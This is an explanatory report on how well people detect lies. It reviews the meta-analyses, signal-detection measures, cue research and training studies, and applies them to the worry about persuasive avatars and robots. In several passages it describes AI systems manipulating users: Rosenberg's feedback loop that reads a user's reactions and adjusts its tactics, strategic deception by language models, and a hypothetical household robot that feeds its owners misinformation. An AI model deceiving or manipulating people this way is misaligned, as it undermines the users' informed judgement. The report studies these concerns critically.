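# How well people detect deception, and what that means for persuasive embodied AI

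## The question and how lie detection is measured

Deception detection is the task of judging whether someone is lying or telling the truth. Psychologists have run experiments on it since the 1940s, mostly with ordinary people who watch or listen to strangers without a polygraph or other aid. The results matter to courts, police forces, and philosophers who ask why we should believe what other people tell us. They now also matter for artificial intelligence, because AI systems can talk to people through a lifelike face, a synthetic voice or a robot body, and some will try to sell something or change someone's mind. Whether people lose anything when such a system replaces a human persuader depends partly on how well they could tell when the human was lying.

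### The worry

Many people suspect that they do lose something. As a short argument, the suspicion runs:

1. People can often spot an insincere speaker, because insincerity produces involuntary signs in the face, voice or body.
2. An AI agent with a face or body gives no such signs, or gives false ones.
3. So an AI agent of this kind removes a protection that people have against human persuaders.

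This is a reconstruction, and the writer who comes closest to it is Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist who worked on early augmented reality and founded Unanimous AI. He has warned for years about what he calls the AI manipulation problem, and his main concern is a feedback loop. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes a conversational system that tries to influence a particular user, senses the user's reaction, adjusts its tactics and tries again. Rosenberg compared it to a thermostat, with the user in place of the house and a sponsor's goal in place of the target temperature. He granted that human salespeople do much the same, but he expected machines to detect more in a face or voice and to record which approaches had worked on whom.

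In a 2025 guest essay for VentureBeat, Rosenberg claimed that when a person tries to influence you, "you can usually sense their motives and honesty", but that you will be unable to size up an AI agent at all. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, called this "emotional asymmetry". The agent can assess the user's emotional state from words, vocal inflections and facial expressions, but the user can read nothing in return, because the emotion in an avatar's face or voice is fabricated, possibly chosen for its effect, and reflects no underlying emotional state. In another VentureBeat guest essay, *AI denial is becoming an enterprise risk*, he added that human reactions to faces evolved in a world where every face that responded to you was human.

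Rosenberg clearly holds that people cannot read the AI agent. He gives only one sentence to the claim that people can read a human persuader, and he offers no evidence for it and does not mention involuntary signs. Emotional asymmetry is also only one of the seven asymmetries he lists, which include the agent's stored knowledge of the user and its training in sales tactics. Much of his case for regulation would still hold if people read each other poorly.

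Graham's *Deception detection research* states the missing premise more fully, as a folk theory that lying stirs up emotion, the emotion shows in visible behaviour, and listeners use that behaviour to catch the liar. Graham cites surveys of 4,840 people across 75 countries by a team under the psychologist Charles Bond. When asked an open-ended question about how they could tell when someone was lying, 63.7% answered that liars avert their gaze. Graham, a philosopher, finds the same belief among other philosophers. Elizabeth Fricker, for example, wrote in 1994 that insincerity "is very frequently betrayed in the speaker's manner". American courts rely on it too. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) quotes model instructions that direct jurors to consider a witness's "demeanor upon the witness stand".

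### Lying, manipulation and sincerity

*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines persuasion as influence that appeals to a person's thinking or decision-making in a way the person could in principle resist. It distinguishes rational persuasion, which openly uses reasons and evidence, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide and so bypasses their reasoning. Deception is manipulation that works by producing false beliefs. Lying is narrower than deception. On a widely accepted definition, a liar says something they do not believe in order to get someone else to believe it.

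A car dealer who mentions only a car's good points tells no lie but may still be manipulating the buyer. Jones and Bergen concede that, because people can use facts selectively, there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion.

The definition of lying is hard to apply to AI because it requires a belief and an intention, and researchers disagree about whether language models have either. Jones and Bergen avoid this dispute by defining deception by its effect on the listener. They use a separate term, strategic deception, for a system that can produce true output but misleads when its instructions or rewards favour doing so.

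Sincerity is agreement between the feeling or intention a speaker displays and the one they have. A speaker can be truthful but insincere, as when a shop assistant describes a phone accurately while faking delight at the customer's company. Rosenberg's complaint about the smiling avatar is mostly about sincerity, whereas most of the experimental evidence is about lies, so findings about lies do not necessarily apply to smiles. An avatar may have no feeling for its smile to match, but somebody has given it an objective, and its manner can hide that objective. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) counts humanlike design itself as deception when it extends to claimed humanlikeness, agency and selfhood. On that view, an avatar could deceive people even if everything it said was true.

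### The agents people can meet

In this report, an embodied AI agent is an AI system that interacts with people through a voice and a visible face or body, either as an on-screen avatar or as a physical robot. Usage varies. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, reserve "embodied" for systems that act in the physical world, while *Embodied AI Agents* (2025) includes virtual characters and contrasts them with "faceless" assistants such as Siri and Alexa. A voice-only agent falls outside this report's definition but raises part of the same worry, because people may think they can both see and hear insincerity.

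By late 2026 real-time avatars no longer need special hardware. *Vidu S1* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that turns an uploaded picture of a real person, a cartoon character or a pet into a moving figure with a voice the user chooses. The user steers the figure by speaking to it. The model produces video at 540p, a modest resolution, at up to 42 frames a second on consumer graphics cards, with no fixed limit on length. The developers have put a demonstration online. According to *How to Build Digital Humans?* (2026), a survey of photorealistic avatars, human observers now find it extremely difficult to tell genuine footage from synthetic.

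Voice agents are moving from phones and speakers into things people wear. Meta has already put AI models that take in sound and images into its Ray-Ban glasses. Rosenberg (2026), in *AIs Are Not Jobs-ian Bicycles of the Mind*, predicts that assistants in earbuds, pendants and glasses will whisper advice throughout the day.

Perlo and colleagues list robots that deliver packages, patrol public spaces as security guards and help care for people in elder-care homes. They also imagine a household robot that folds laundry and regularly gives its owners small amounts of misinformation. They present this as a risk to prepare for and report no case of it.

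### The standard experiment

To measure how well people detect lies, researchers need statements they can check. In the usual experiment, people called senders lie or tell the truth, and people called judges decide which they did. A sender might describe a film they have just watched, give an opinion of a painting, or deny having taken part in a mock crime. The experimenters typically record these statements and play them to the judges, who know that some are lies but not how many. Each judge then marks every statement as a lie or a truth, though some studies use a rating scale instead.

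Bond and DePaulo reviewed 206 reports of such experiments. In a typical experiment, 41 judges each assessed 16 messages, each 52 seconds long and from a different sender. Usually the judges could both see and hear the sender. The review left out studies in which the judges already knew the senders, had received training or had a technical aid such as a polygraph. Its results therefore describe quick, unassisted judgements of strangers.

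Critics have long complained that students who lie on an experimenter's instructions have little to fear and so show few signs of lying. An article from the National Communication Association sets three conditions for realistic material, including that the researchers know for certain what the truth is and that the senders decide for themselves whether to lie. These two conditions are hard to meet together, because nobody has arranged in advance to check a lie that someone tells unprompted. Some researchers use recordings of police interviews in which later evidence established who had lied.

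Experimenters normally make half of the messages lies, as they did for 343 of the 384 groups of judges in Bond and DePaulo's review. With that split, a judge who guesses at random will be right 50% of the time on average, and so will a judge who believes every message.

Researchers report more than one figure because a trusting judge and a guessing judge can get the same score. Truth accuracy is the share of truths that judges call true, and lie accuracy is the share of lies that they call lies. Truth bias is the tendency to judge more messages true than chance or the evidence warrants. When half the messages are lies, judges with a truth bias call more than 50% of all messages true.

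The base rate, meaning the share of messages that are lies, also affects the score. A judge who matches Bond and DePaulo's averages correctly identifies 61% of truths and 47% of lies. If half the messages are lies, this judge is right 54% of the time. If only one in ten is a lie, the same judge is right about 60% of the time without being any better at telling lies from truths, and someone who believes every message is right 90% of the time.

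### Separating discrimination from bias

Zloteanu and Vuorre (2024), in *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis*, object that the percentage of correct answers mixes two things: how well a judge can tell lies from truths, and how ready the judge is to say "lie". They recommend signal detection theory, a framework that psychologists use for decisions under uncertainty. It treats a lie as the signal and sorts the judge's answers into four kinds. With the averages above, the shares are:

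| | Judge answers "lie" | Judge answers "truth" |
|---|---|---|
| Sender lied | 47% (hit) | 53% (miss) |
| Sender told the truth | 39% (false alarm) | 61% (correct rejection) |

The hit rate, H, is the same thing as lie accuracy. The false-alarm rate, F, is whatever truth accuracy leaves over.

In this theory, every message strikes the judge as deceptive to some degree. Plotted on a line, these impressions form two bell curves, one for truths and one for lies, which have the same spread in the simplest version. The judge says "lie" whenever an impression passes a threshold. The measure of discrimination, d' (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the curves' peaks in standard deviations. The measure of bias, the criterion c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the peaks.

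To get from percentages to these quantities, researchers use the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Under the model, z(H) equals d'/2 − c and z(F) equals −d'/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d', and adding them gives c:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

For the figures in the table, z(0.47) is about −0.075 and z(0.39) is about −0.279. Hence:

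d' ≈ −0.075 + 0.279 ≈ 0.20

c ≈ −(−0.075 − 0.279) / 2 ≈ 0.18

A d' of 0.20 means that the two curves almost coincide. Shown one lie and one truth side by side, a judge with this d' would find the lie the more suspicious of the two about 56% of the time, where a d' of 1 would give 76%. The positive c means that the threshold sits on the far side of the midpoint, so a message has to look rather more deceptive than the halfway mark before the judge will call it a lie. In words, such judges barely discriminate, and they lean towards belief. (The calculation uses pooled averages, so it describes a composite judge and hides differences between individuals.)

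Now imagine a suspicious judge who says "lie" for 61% of lies and 53% of truths. This judge has the same d' as the one in the table, 0.20, and only c has changed, to −0.18. Lie accuracy alone would make the suspicious judge look far better at catching lies. Similarly, Bond and DePaulo found that experiments with higher lie accuracy tended to have lower truth accuracy, with a correlation of −0.53. They concluded that the differences come largely from how readily judges say "lie".

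The choice of measure should matter little for assessing how well people tell lies from truths. *How Analytic Approaches Shape Deception Detection Results*, a reanalysis of 14 experiments with 32,776 judgements, reports that percentage correct and signal-detection sensitivity were almost perfectly correlated. The two measures of bias diverged, however, so claims about how trusting people are need more care.

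The belief that people can sense a human persuader's honesty is a belief about d'. High accuracy on lies would not be enough to support it, because someone who judges every statement to be a lie catches every liar. If an avatar's face carries no information about honesty, it could reduce d' to zero for anyone relying on the face. An avatar could also leave d' unchanged and raise c by looking so warm that people need more evidence before they doubt it. Rosenberg's smiling façade could do either, and an experiment that reported only the percentage of correct answers might not distinguish these effects.

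## How accurately people tell lies from truths

### The 54% result

Bond and DePaulo looked for every English-language experiment in which people judged strangers' honesty on the spot. They found 206 reports, dating back to 1941, 73 of them unpublished. In these experiments, 24,483 judges assessed 6,651 messages from 4,435 senders. On average, judges were right 54% of the time, correctly classifying 47% of lies and 61% of truths. Their verdicts were therefore weak evidence either way. When half the messages were lies, a judgment that a statement was a lie, or that it was true, was correct roughly 55% of the time.

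Average accuracy varies little from one experiment to another. Among the 292 groups of judges who gave simple lie-or-truth answers, the worst averaged 31% and the best 73%, but fewer than one group in seven scored above 60%. The extreme scores came from small experiments, where chance has more effect on the average. In one of the largest experiments, 161 judges each assessed 64 messages and were right 54.3% of the time. Unpublished experiments found almost the same accuracy as published ones, so selective publication does not seem to have biased the results. Accuracy has not changed much since then, with control groups in avatar experiments from 2026 scoring 52 to 54%.

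The review left out senders younger than 17, but adults seem to be no better at detecting children's lies than other adults' lies. Palo Alto University's *(In)Accuracy of Adults' Deception Detection in Children Equal to Chance* summarises a 2017 meta-analysis, which found that adults, including professionals, generally do no better than chance with children.

### Why the effect size looks bigger than the ability

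Bond and DePaulo also report a more favourable measure, a standardised difference (d) of about 0.40 between truths and lies, which they note is larger than roughly 60% of 474 effects from other research in social psychology. But the average d' in the same experiments was only 0.24, which corresponds to 55% correct at best.

Both d' and d divide a difference by a standard deviation. The standard deviation for d' measures how much impressions vary from one message to the next, while the one for d measures how much judges vary, usually after the researchers have averaged each judge's answers over several messages. Averaging cancels out much of the noise, which makes the divisor smaller and d larger.

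Suppose that all judges have the same ability and call 61% of truths and 53% of lies true, a gap of 8 percentage points. If each judge hears eight truths and eight lies, chance alone will give their scores a standard deviation of about 17 points, which makes d about 0.46. If each hears 32 of each kind, the standard deviation halves and d doubles to about 0.92, even though the judges' ability hasn't changed.

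A large d can therefore show that judges as a group have some ability, which may be what a researcher wants to know. But a customer has to reach one verdict about one salesperson, and for that problem d' or the plain percentage is the better guide.

### What changes the result

Bond and DePaulo then sorted the experiments by type. The table gives the average accuracy for each type and the share of all messages that the judges called true.

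| Type of experiment | Correct | Judged true |
|---|---|---|
| Picture only | 50.5% | 52.2% |
| Sound only | 53.0% | 58.8% |
| Picture and sound | 54.0% | 56.3% |
| Sender has no special motivation | 53.4% | 57.2% |
| Sender has a motive to be believed | 53.9% | 53.4% |
| Sender has no time to prepare | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| Sender has time to prepare | 53.7% | 55.5% |
| Sender is not interacting with anyone | 52.6% | 54.5% |
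| Sender is talking to the judge | 52.3% | 65.3% |
| Sender is talking to someone else | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Lay judges | 53.3% | 55.7% |
| Professional judges | 54.5% | 52.3% |

Experiments of different types also differ in other ways, so Bond and DePaulo separately compiled experiments that varied one factor and held the rest constant. There are fewer of these controlled comparisons, but they deserve more weight where the two kinds of comparison disagree.

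The first three rows matter most for avatars. Judges who could see but not hear the sender were practically guessing. In the controlled comparisons, they did worse than judges who had sound alone, sound with picture, or only a written transcript, and those three groups did not differ significantly from one another. Seeing only the face gave a d of 0.01 and seeing only the body gave −0.15, so neither helped. Relatively few experiments used transcripts, but what little ability people have seems to come mostly from the words, which suggests that a visible human face offers little protection.

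When experimenters varied whether senders had time to prepare, judges did slightly better with unprepared senders. Comparisons across experiments were mixed but leaned the same way. The two percentages in the table do not differ significantly, but d was higher for unprepared senders, at 0.44 against 0.37. Familiarity helped a little more, with judges averaging 55.9% when they had already seen or heard a sender and 52.3% when they had not.

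Talking to the sender made people more trusting without making them more accurate. Judges called 65% of messages true when the sender was speaking to them, and 55.5% when they watched the sender talk to someone else. Bond and DePaulo suggest that this is because people are reluctant to imply that the person in front of them is a liar. In the controlled comparisons, conversation partners and onlookers were about equally good at telling lies from truths.

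These experiments may still underestimate how much conversation helps people detect lies. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) reports the view of the communication researcher Tim Levine and his team that nearly all earlier studies had judges passively watch for "tells", whereas real interrogators ask strategic questions. But being in the room and asking questions is not enough. In a test of 30 police officers, some chose how to interrogate students playing guilty or innocent suspects and the rest watched on video, and neither group did better than chance.

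The 54% figure also measures only how well people detect lies from speech and behaviour, without the help of context. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) gave judges information about whether the sender had an incentive to lie, and the judges detected lies almost perfectly. Lies will rarely be that easy to detect in real life, because the experimenters had designed an incentive that predicted lying.

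### Confidence and professional experience

People cannot tell when they have judged lies and truths well. *The accuracy-confidence correlation in the detection of deception* (DePaulo, Charlton and colleagues, 1997) pooled 18 samples and found a correlation of .04 between confidence and accuracy, not significantly different from zero. Confident judges were more likely to believe what they heard, whether or not it was true. People were also more confident when they had a closer relationship with the person they were judging. Feeling sure that a familiar salesperson is honest is therefore poor evidence that they are.

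Police officers, judges, psychiatrists and other professionals typically tell lies from truths no better than lay people do. In 19 studies that gave both groups the same messages, Bond and DePaulo found no advantage for the professionals, who scored very slightly lower. Across the whole literature, professionals scored a point higher, but that lead disappeared once Bond and DePaulo adjusted for other differences between the experiments. Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) also concluded that professionals typically perform no better. Professionals do tend to be more suspicious than lay people, and are often more confident.

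Suspicious people who are confident in their judgment can do a lot of damage. Smithsonian magazine's *Why You Can't Spot a Liar Just by Looking* describes two American teenagers whom detectives wrongly judged to be lying. They thought Marty Tankleff was too calm after he found his mother dead and his father dying, and Jeffrey Deskovic too distraught after a classmate was killed. Tankleff spent 17 years in prison and Deskovic nearly 16 before courts cleared them.

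A few results suggest that some professionals detect lies better than other people do. *A Few Can Catch a Liar*, a 1999 article by the psychologist Paul Ekman and two colleagues, reports high accuracy in two law-enforcement groups and a select group of clinical psychologists, who judged videotapes of people lying or telling the truth about their opinions. Ekman and his colleagues took this as evidence that behavioural clues to lying exist and that some people can read them in real time. Bond and DePaulo doubted such findings in general. They wrote that researchers occasionally find detection rates of about 70%, but only for some of the judges and on tests with few messages, which is what random variation would produce.

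Charles Bond later objected to the attention that this article and an earlier one had received. The researchers he criticized replied in *Scoring and reporting* that he was alleging incompetence in one case and suppression of data in the other, based on a "tortured re-interpretation" of an unpublished manuscript.

### Whether training helps

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 experiments that compared trained judges with an untrained control group. Training improved overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations between judges. The judges assessed about 20 messages each on average, so luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. An improvement of 0.33 standard deviations is then roughly four percentage points, enough to raise a judge's accuracy from 54% to 58%.

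Courses about what people say, such as how detailed and coherent an account is, produced a gain of 0.65, or about seven points, while courses on body language and tone of voice produced a gain of 0.28. Telling judges after each answer whether they had been right produced a gain of 0.19, which fell to almost nothing once Hauch and colleagues removed one unusual experiment. Published experiments also showed larger gains than unpublished ones, 0.37 against 0.20, so the true effect may be smaller than the average.

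Only 11 of the 30 experiments reported accuracy for lies and truths separately. In those, training raised accuracy on lies by 0.42 and barely changed accuracy on truths. If training had only made people more suspicious, accuracy on truths would have fallen, so some of the improvement probably came from a better ability to tell lies from truths. Courses that taught people to recognise truthful accounts mainly raised accuracy on truths. *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026) similarly found that, without any training, beliefs about verbal cues were associated with better detection of truths but not of lies.

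Some training programmes teach people to recognise fleeting facial expressions, on the theory that these reveal feelings a person is trying to hide. In an experiment with 90 participants, people who had trained on one such tool did no better at spotting lies than people who had taken a bogus course or none at all. Overall accuracy was slightly below chance.

Training people to ask better questions looks more promising than training them to watch the speaker. Smithsonian magazine reports an experiment by the psychologist Maria Hartwig, who taught 41 police trainees to hold back their evidence while a suspect talked, so that liars would contradict it. These trainees correctly identified liars about 85% of the time, compared with 55% for 41 trainees who had not yet taken the course.

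### Whether some people have a gift

People differ little in their ability to tell lies from truths, so the average of 54% is unlikely to reflect a few excellent lie detectors among many people who are guessing. Some judges will score well by luck, especially on a short test, so in 2008 Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo used data from 247 samples to estimate how much ability varied after allowing for random error. Measured by the percentage of lies detected, the standard deviation in ability was less than one point, and the best judges did no better than luck would predict. Judges differed much more in how readily they believed others. The people being judged also differed, and some seemed honest whether or not they were lying.

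Maureen O'Sullivan and Ekman thought they had found exceptions. They gave large numbers of people three difficult tests, on which average scores were close to 50%, and called those who scored at least 80% on two or more "wizards". In 2007 Bond and Ahmet Uysal replied that chance could explain the results. This is a serious objection, because someone who guesses on a ten-item test will score 80% or more about 5.5% of the time, and about nine guessers in every thousand will reach that score on at least two of three such tests. If enough people are tested, some will therefore qualify as wizards by guessing.

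O'Sullivan answered that Bond and Uysal had misrepresented the selection procedure and ignored one class of experts. She could also point out that, by a later count, none of the 50 high scorers came from the thousands of college students the researchers had examined. If luck alone explained the high scores, some students should have scored high too, at least if they had all taken the full set of tests.

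Testing high scorers again can show whether they are skilled or lucky, since luck should not last. In *Deception Detection Expertise*, Gary Bond (2008) showed students and law-enforcement staff videotaped statements by paroled felons. He identified two correctional officers who scored above 80% in a first assessment and about 90% in a second. This is the best evidence that some people have a gift for detecting lies, but it concerns only two people.

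Ordinary judges are less consistent. *The reliability of lie detection performance* (2009) describes experiments in which university students judged video clips in two sessions a week apart. Their scores were stable when they watched children answer yes-or-no questions about a misdeed, though they found all types of lie hard to detect. When they watched adults give true or invented accounts, doing well in one session did not predict doing well in the next. A few people may well be gifted at detecting lies, but someone who has done it well once has little reason to think they are one of them.

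### The objection that nothing was at stake

Police trainers commonly object that in most of this research, as Joseph Buckley told Smithsonian magazine, "the 'guilty' people had nothing at stake." Buckley is president of John E. Reid and Associates, which trains thousands of officers a year in behaviour-based lie detection, so he has an interest in the answer, but his point is reasonable. Hartwig and Bond (2014), in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues*, call the theory behind it the leakage hypothesis, which holds that a liar with a lot to lose feels fear, guilt or disgust strong enough to show in the face and voice.

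Some experimenters have tried to make senders care, for example by paying them if they are believed. In 20 studies that varied motivation directly, Bond and DePaulo found that judges were somewhat more accurate with motivated senders (d = 0.17), which modestly supports the objection. Across all experiments, they found no such benefit, even though the high-motivation group included real suspects in serious crimes. Motivated senders did look less honest overall. On silent video, judges believed 54% of messages from unmotivated senders and 47% from motivated ones. Bond and DePaulo think this is because people who fear being disbelieved look anxious, and honest people can fear it as much as liars do.

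Samantha Mann, a psychologist at the University of Portsmouth, and her colleague Aldert Vrij selected three statements known to be true and three known to be lies from hours of police interviews with a convicted killer. According to Smithsonian magazine, 65 English police officers watched the clips and were right 64% of the time. The interviews were in Dutch, so the officers could judge only nonverbal behaviour. Those who relied on stereotypes, such as liars looking away, did worst. The killer kept eye contact and did not fidget when he lied.

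The stakes were very high, and the officers' 64% accuracy is clearly better than usual. But all six clips showed the same man. If his three lies happened to look different from his three truths, every officer would find them easier to tell apart, and testing more officers on the same clips would not show whether other killers behave the same way.

*Detecting true lies*, by Mann, Vrij and Ray Bull, goes further because it used several suspects. Its 99 police officers watched videotaped interviews and again distinguished lies from truths more accurately than people usually do in laboratory experiments. Officers tended to be more accurate if they mentioned cues in the suspect's story, and less accurate if they mentioned gaze aversion and fidgeting. A later study by Vrij, Mann and two colleagues tested officers repeatedly on high-stakes lies and found that they were 72% accurate. A commentator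 in The Psychologist called this sort of research a crucial step towards helping the police, though harder to do than experiments with students.

Results were different with other high-stakes material. Mann and Vrij showed 52 Dutch officers televised press conferences in which people talked about relatives who had been killed. Some of the speakers were the killers. The officers did no better than chance, according to Smithsonian magazine, and those who thought the displays of emotion were genuine did worst. A man who has murdered his wife may be truly upset, out of remorse or fear of arrest, so real distress does not show that he is innocent.

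Hartwig and Bond tested the objection on a larger scale, with 144 samples and 26,866 messages. They measured how accurately a statistical formula, rather than human judges, could separate lies from truths using two or more coded features of speech or behaviour. Its accuracy was nearly 70%, and about the same whatever the setting, the sender's motivation or the strength of the emotion involved. If high stakes made liars show more signs of lying, the formula should have been more accurate when stakes were high.

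This finding concerns how much information the behaviour contains, although Smithsonian magazine presents it as a finding about how well people detect lies. It also doesn't show that people could reach 70% by trying harder. A formula can weigh coded features more consistently than a listener can in the middle of a conversation, and its accuracy will be overstated if researchers test it on the same messages they used to build it. Still, people probably don't lose much accuracy by relying on the wrong signs. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) attributes their poor accuracy mainly to the weakness of the signs themselves.

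Raising the stakes can make innocent people look guilty. Mann asked half of 60 volunteers to hide an envelope of foreign currency on a ferry, while two researchers walked around comparing passengers' faces with photographs on a phone. Observers who later watched videos of the volunteers picked out the "smugglers" correctly 39.2% of the time, well below chance. The smugglers were trying to look normal, while the other volunteers were surprised that somebody was staring at them.

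The police recordings are good evidence that accuracy can reach the mid-sixties or a little higher with some suspects. They do not show that high stakes are the reason, since the clips also differ from laboratory material in length, subject and the people in them. Even if high stakes do make lies easier to detect, that gives little support to the belief that people can tell when an ordinary persuader is lying. A salesperson who exaggerates every day risks little by doing it once more, and is much closer to the student in the laboratory than to the murder suspect.

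### Unconscious lie detection

Another defence of intuition is that people detect lies unconsciously, but then judge less accurately because they think about it. Bond and DePaulo excluded indirect measures of such detection, so their average cannot rule it out.

In 2014 Leanne ten Brinke, Dayna Stimson and Dana Carney reported two experiments that supported the idea. Participants watched videos of people denying a mock theft, some of whom had taken the money. They did no better than chance when asked directly who was lying. The researchers then measured reaction times. In one experiment, participants sorted photographs of the suspects alongside words such as "honest" and "deceitful". In the other, a suspect's face flashed up just before each word, too briefly to be noticed. On average, participants responded slightly faster when a liar's face went with a word about deceit or a truth-teller's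 with a word about honesty. The researchers concluded that the indirect measures were more accurate than deliberate judgement.

Volker Franz and Ulrike von Luxburg disputed this in 2015, arguing that a difference between two averages can be statistically significant and still be almost useless for classifying individual cases. If two bell curves lie a quarter of a standard deviation apart, a large enough experiment will detect the gap, but the best possible threshold between them will sort only about 55% of cases correctly. When Franz and von Luxburg used the original reaction times to classify each suspect as a liar or a truth-teller, accuracy was close to chance, and they found no evidence that it was better than that of the direct answers. The original comparison had judged the direct answers by their accuracy on individual cases, but the reaction times only by whether their averages differed.

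The statistical criticism does not settle whether the small difference in reaction times is real. Even if it is, such a reaction can protect listeners only if it affects their decisions, and the participants' own verdicts showed no benefit from it.

Later research has also cast doubt on a related claim from some earlier experiments, that people judge honesty better after a distraction because it gives unconscious thought time to work. In two experiments in 2015, Wen Ying Moi and David Shanks had 226 people judge video recordings either immediately, after deliberating or after a distracting task. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the three conditions. A 2016 review by Chris Street and Miguel Vadillo found that research on unconscious lie detection shared two weaknesses with other research on unconscious thinking. Its results did not replicate reliably, and its experiments could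 not rule out conscious thought as the explanation.

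## Why lies barely show and why some speakers look honest

### Leakage theory

In 1969, Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen proposed a scientific version of the belief that liars give themselves away. They argued that people who hide a feeling control some parts of the body better than others, so the feeling leaks through the parts they neglect. Most people pay attention to their faces and forget about their legs and feet, so Ekman and Friesen expected the legs and feet to leak more. They also thought that a hidden feeling could show on the face for a fraction of a second before the person suppressed it. Ekman later added signs of mental effort to the theory and applied it mainly to high-stakes lies.

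For a speaker's behaviour to reveal a lie, lying has to change what the speaker feels or thinks, the change has to show in the behaviour, and the listener has to notice. Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, calls all accounts that work this way "cue theories". Ekman's theory is mainly about emotion. Aldert Vrij's is about mental effort, and he argues that interviewers may have to make lying harder before any signs appear.

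Lying changes how people feel. *Deceptively simple* describes an experiment in which 51 participants told lies and truths and judged one another. They reported far more guilt, anxiety and mental effort when they lied, by 1.2 to 1.8 standard deviations. They also took longer to respond, averaging 6.5 seconds for lies and 4.6 seconds for truths. Yet very little of this was apparent to the participants judging them, who were right only 54.1% of the time, which is the usual result.

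### What liars do differently

*Cues to Deception*, a 2003 meta-analysis by Bella DePaulo and colleagues, covered 120 studies and 158 possible cues. Most of the cues had no reliable connection with lying, and the rest were generally weak. Among cues studied at least ten times, the largest differences Levine lists are that lies contain fewer details (d = −0.30) and liars sound more uncertain (d = 0.30). Nervousness, vocal tension and a higher voice came next, with values between 0.21 and 0.27. Pupil dilation had a slightly larger difference, at 0.39, but few people can observe it during a conversation.

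A difference of 0.30 is small. Even the best possible threshold would sort only about 56% of lies and truths correctly.

The behaviours that leakage theory and folk wisdom single out were weaker cues to lying. Liars made as much eye contact as truth-tellers (d = 0.01, 32 studies) and smiled as much (d = 0.00, 27 studies). They moved their legs and feet slightly less, if there was any difference at all (28 studies).

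Even the better cues have looked weaker as evidence has accumulated. The effect size for vocal pitch was very large in a 1981 meta-analysis, at 2.26, but had fallen to 0.21 by 2003. The effect for pupil dilation fell from 1.49 to 0.39 over the same period. Levine also found that in the 2003 data, the most studied cues tended to have the smallest effects.

One explanation is that many of the early findings were flukes. Timothy Luke, a psychologist, argued in 2019 that small studies and selective publication may have greatly inflated the published effects, and that we cannot tell from the literature which cues are real. In an experiment with 20 liars and 20 truth-tellers, a difference must be about 0.64 standard deviations to reach statistical significance. If the true difference is 0.1, the result will usually not be significant, and when it is, the measured effect will be at least six times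 too big. If journals prefer significant results, later reviewers will average these inflated effects.

Levine thinks the differences are often real but specific to the people and statements in each experiment. He came to this view after a 2005 experiment in which he and his colleagues taught one group of judges to look for four cues that earlier research had linked to lying, and taught another group four useless ones. The judges taught the useless cues did better than untrained judges, and those taught the supposedly valid cues did worst. When the researchers later coded the recordings, they found that three of the four supposedly valid cues did distinguish lies from truths, but in the opposite direction from earlier research.

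Those recordings showed only two senders, who told four lies and four truths each. Their lies and truths differed on only four cues, by a modest 0.20 to 0.35 standard deviations, while the two people differed from each other by up to 2.72 standard deviations. A judge who had never met them would therefore have learned more about who was speaking than about whether that person was lying.

Two senders are too few to establish a general rule, and Levine's explanation doesn't exclude Luke's. Effects from flukes and from local patterns would both shrink towards zero as more studies are done. The difference matters to someone who knows the speaker well, because they could learn and use a local pattern, but it doesn't matter for judging strangers.

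### Why weak cues matter more than wrong beliefs

People also hold false beliefs about lying, such as that liars look away. Psychologists long assumed that these beliefs were a main reason people detect lies poorly, which would mean that better information could fix the problem. Maria Hartwig and Charles Bond tested this in *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* using the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed to study how people judge things they cannot observe directly.

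Suppose a musician plays the same tune several times, trying to sound sad, then angry, then happy, and a listener has to guess the intended emotion from cues such as tempo and loudness. The listener's accuracy depends on how well those cues reflect the intention, how consistently the listener responds to them, and whether the listener gives weight to the right ones. Lie detection has the same structure, because the judge can only infer whether the sender is lying from the sender's words and behaviour.

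Hartwig and Bond collected 153 samples of senders and found which cues correlated with suspicion, regardless of how judges said they made their decisions. They then compared these correlations with DePaulo's data on actual lying. In the table, a positive number means that people who show more of the cue attract more suspicion, or are more likely to be lying.

| Cue | Correlation with suspicion | Correlation with lying |
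|---|---|---|
| Seems competent | −.59 | −.02 |
| Seems ambivalent or inconsistent | .49 | .19 |
| Gives a plausible account | −.47 | −.11 |
| Has a pleasant face | −.44 | −.05 |
| Sounds uncertain | .43 | .14 |
| Gives many details | −.37 | −.20 |
| Has a pleasant voice | −.31 | −.04 |
| Seems nervous | .30 | .12 |
| Averts their gaze | .28 | .05 |
| Speaks in a higher pitch | .07 | .14 |

Judges were most suspicious of people who seemed incompetent, but the correlation between competence and actual lying was −.02. That figure rests on only three studies with 90 senders, so a real connection may exist, but there is no evidence that it is nearly as strong as judges assume. People name gaze aversion as a sign of lying more often than any other cue, yet it influenced judges' verdicts less than 30 of the other cues did.

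So people judge deception more sensibly than their own accounts of how they do it suggest. Across 57 cues, those that aroused more suspicion also tended to be more strongly linked to lying (r = .59). In the 25 samples where researchers had measured both in the same senders, the correlation was .72. Hartwig and Bond found no cue that judges reliably interpreted in the wrong direction. Judges mostly overreacted to the cues, which on average correlated about .25 with suspicion and .09 with lying.

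To find out what limits accuracy, Hartwig and Bond used the lens model equation:

accuracy = R(lying) × R(judgment) × G

Accuracy here is the correlation between lying and being thought a liar. R(lying) measures how well the best weighted combination of cues predicts whether someone is lying, and R(judgment) how well a combination of the same cues predicts whether judges will think so. G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It would be 1 if judges weighted the cues perfectly. The estimates were:

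.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

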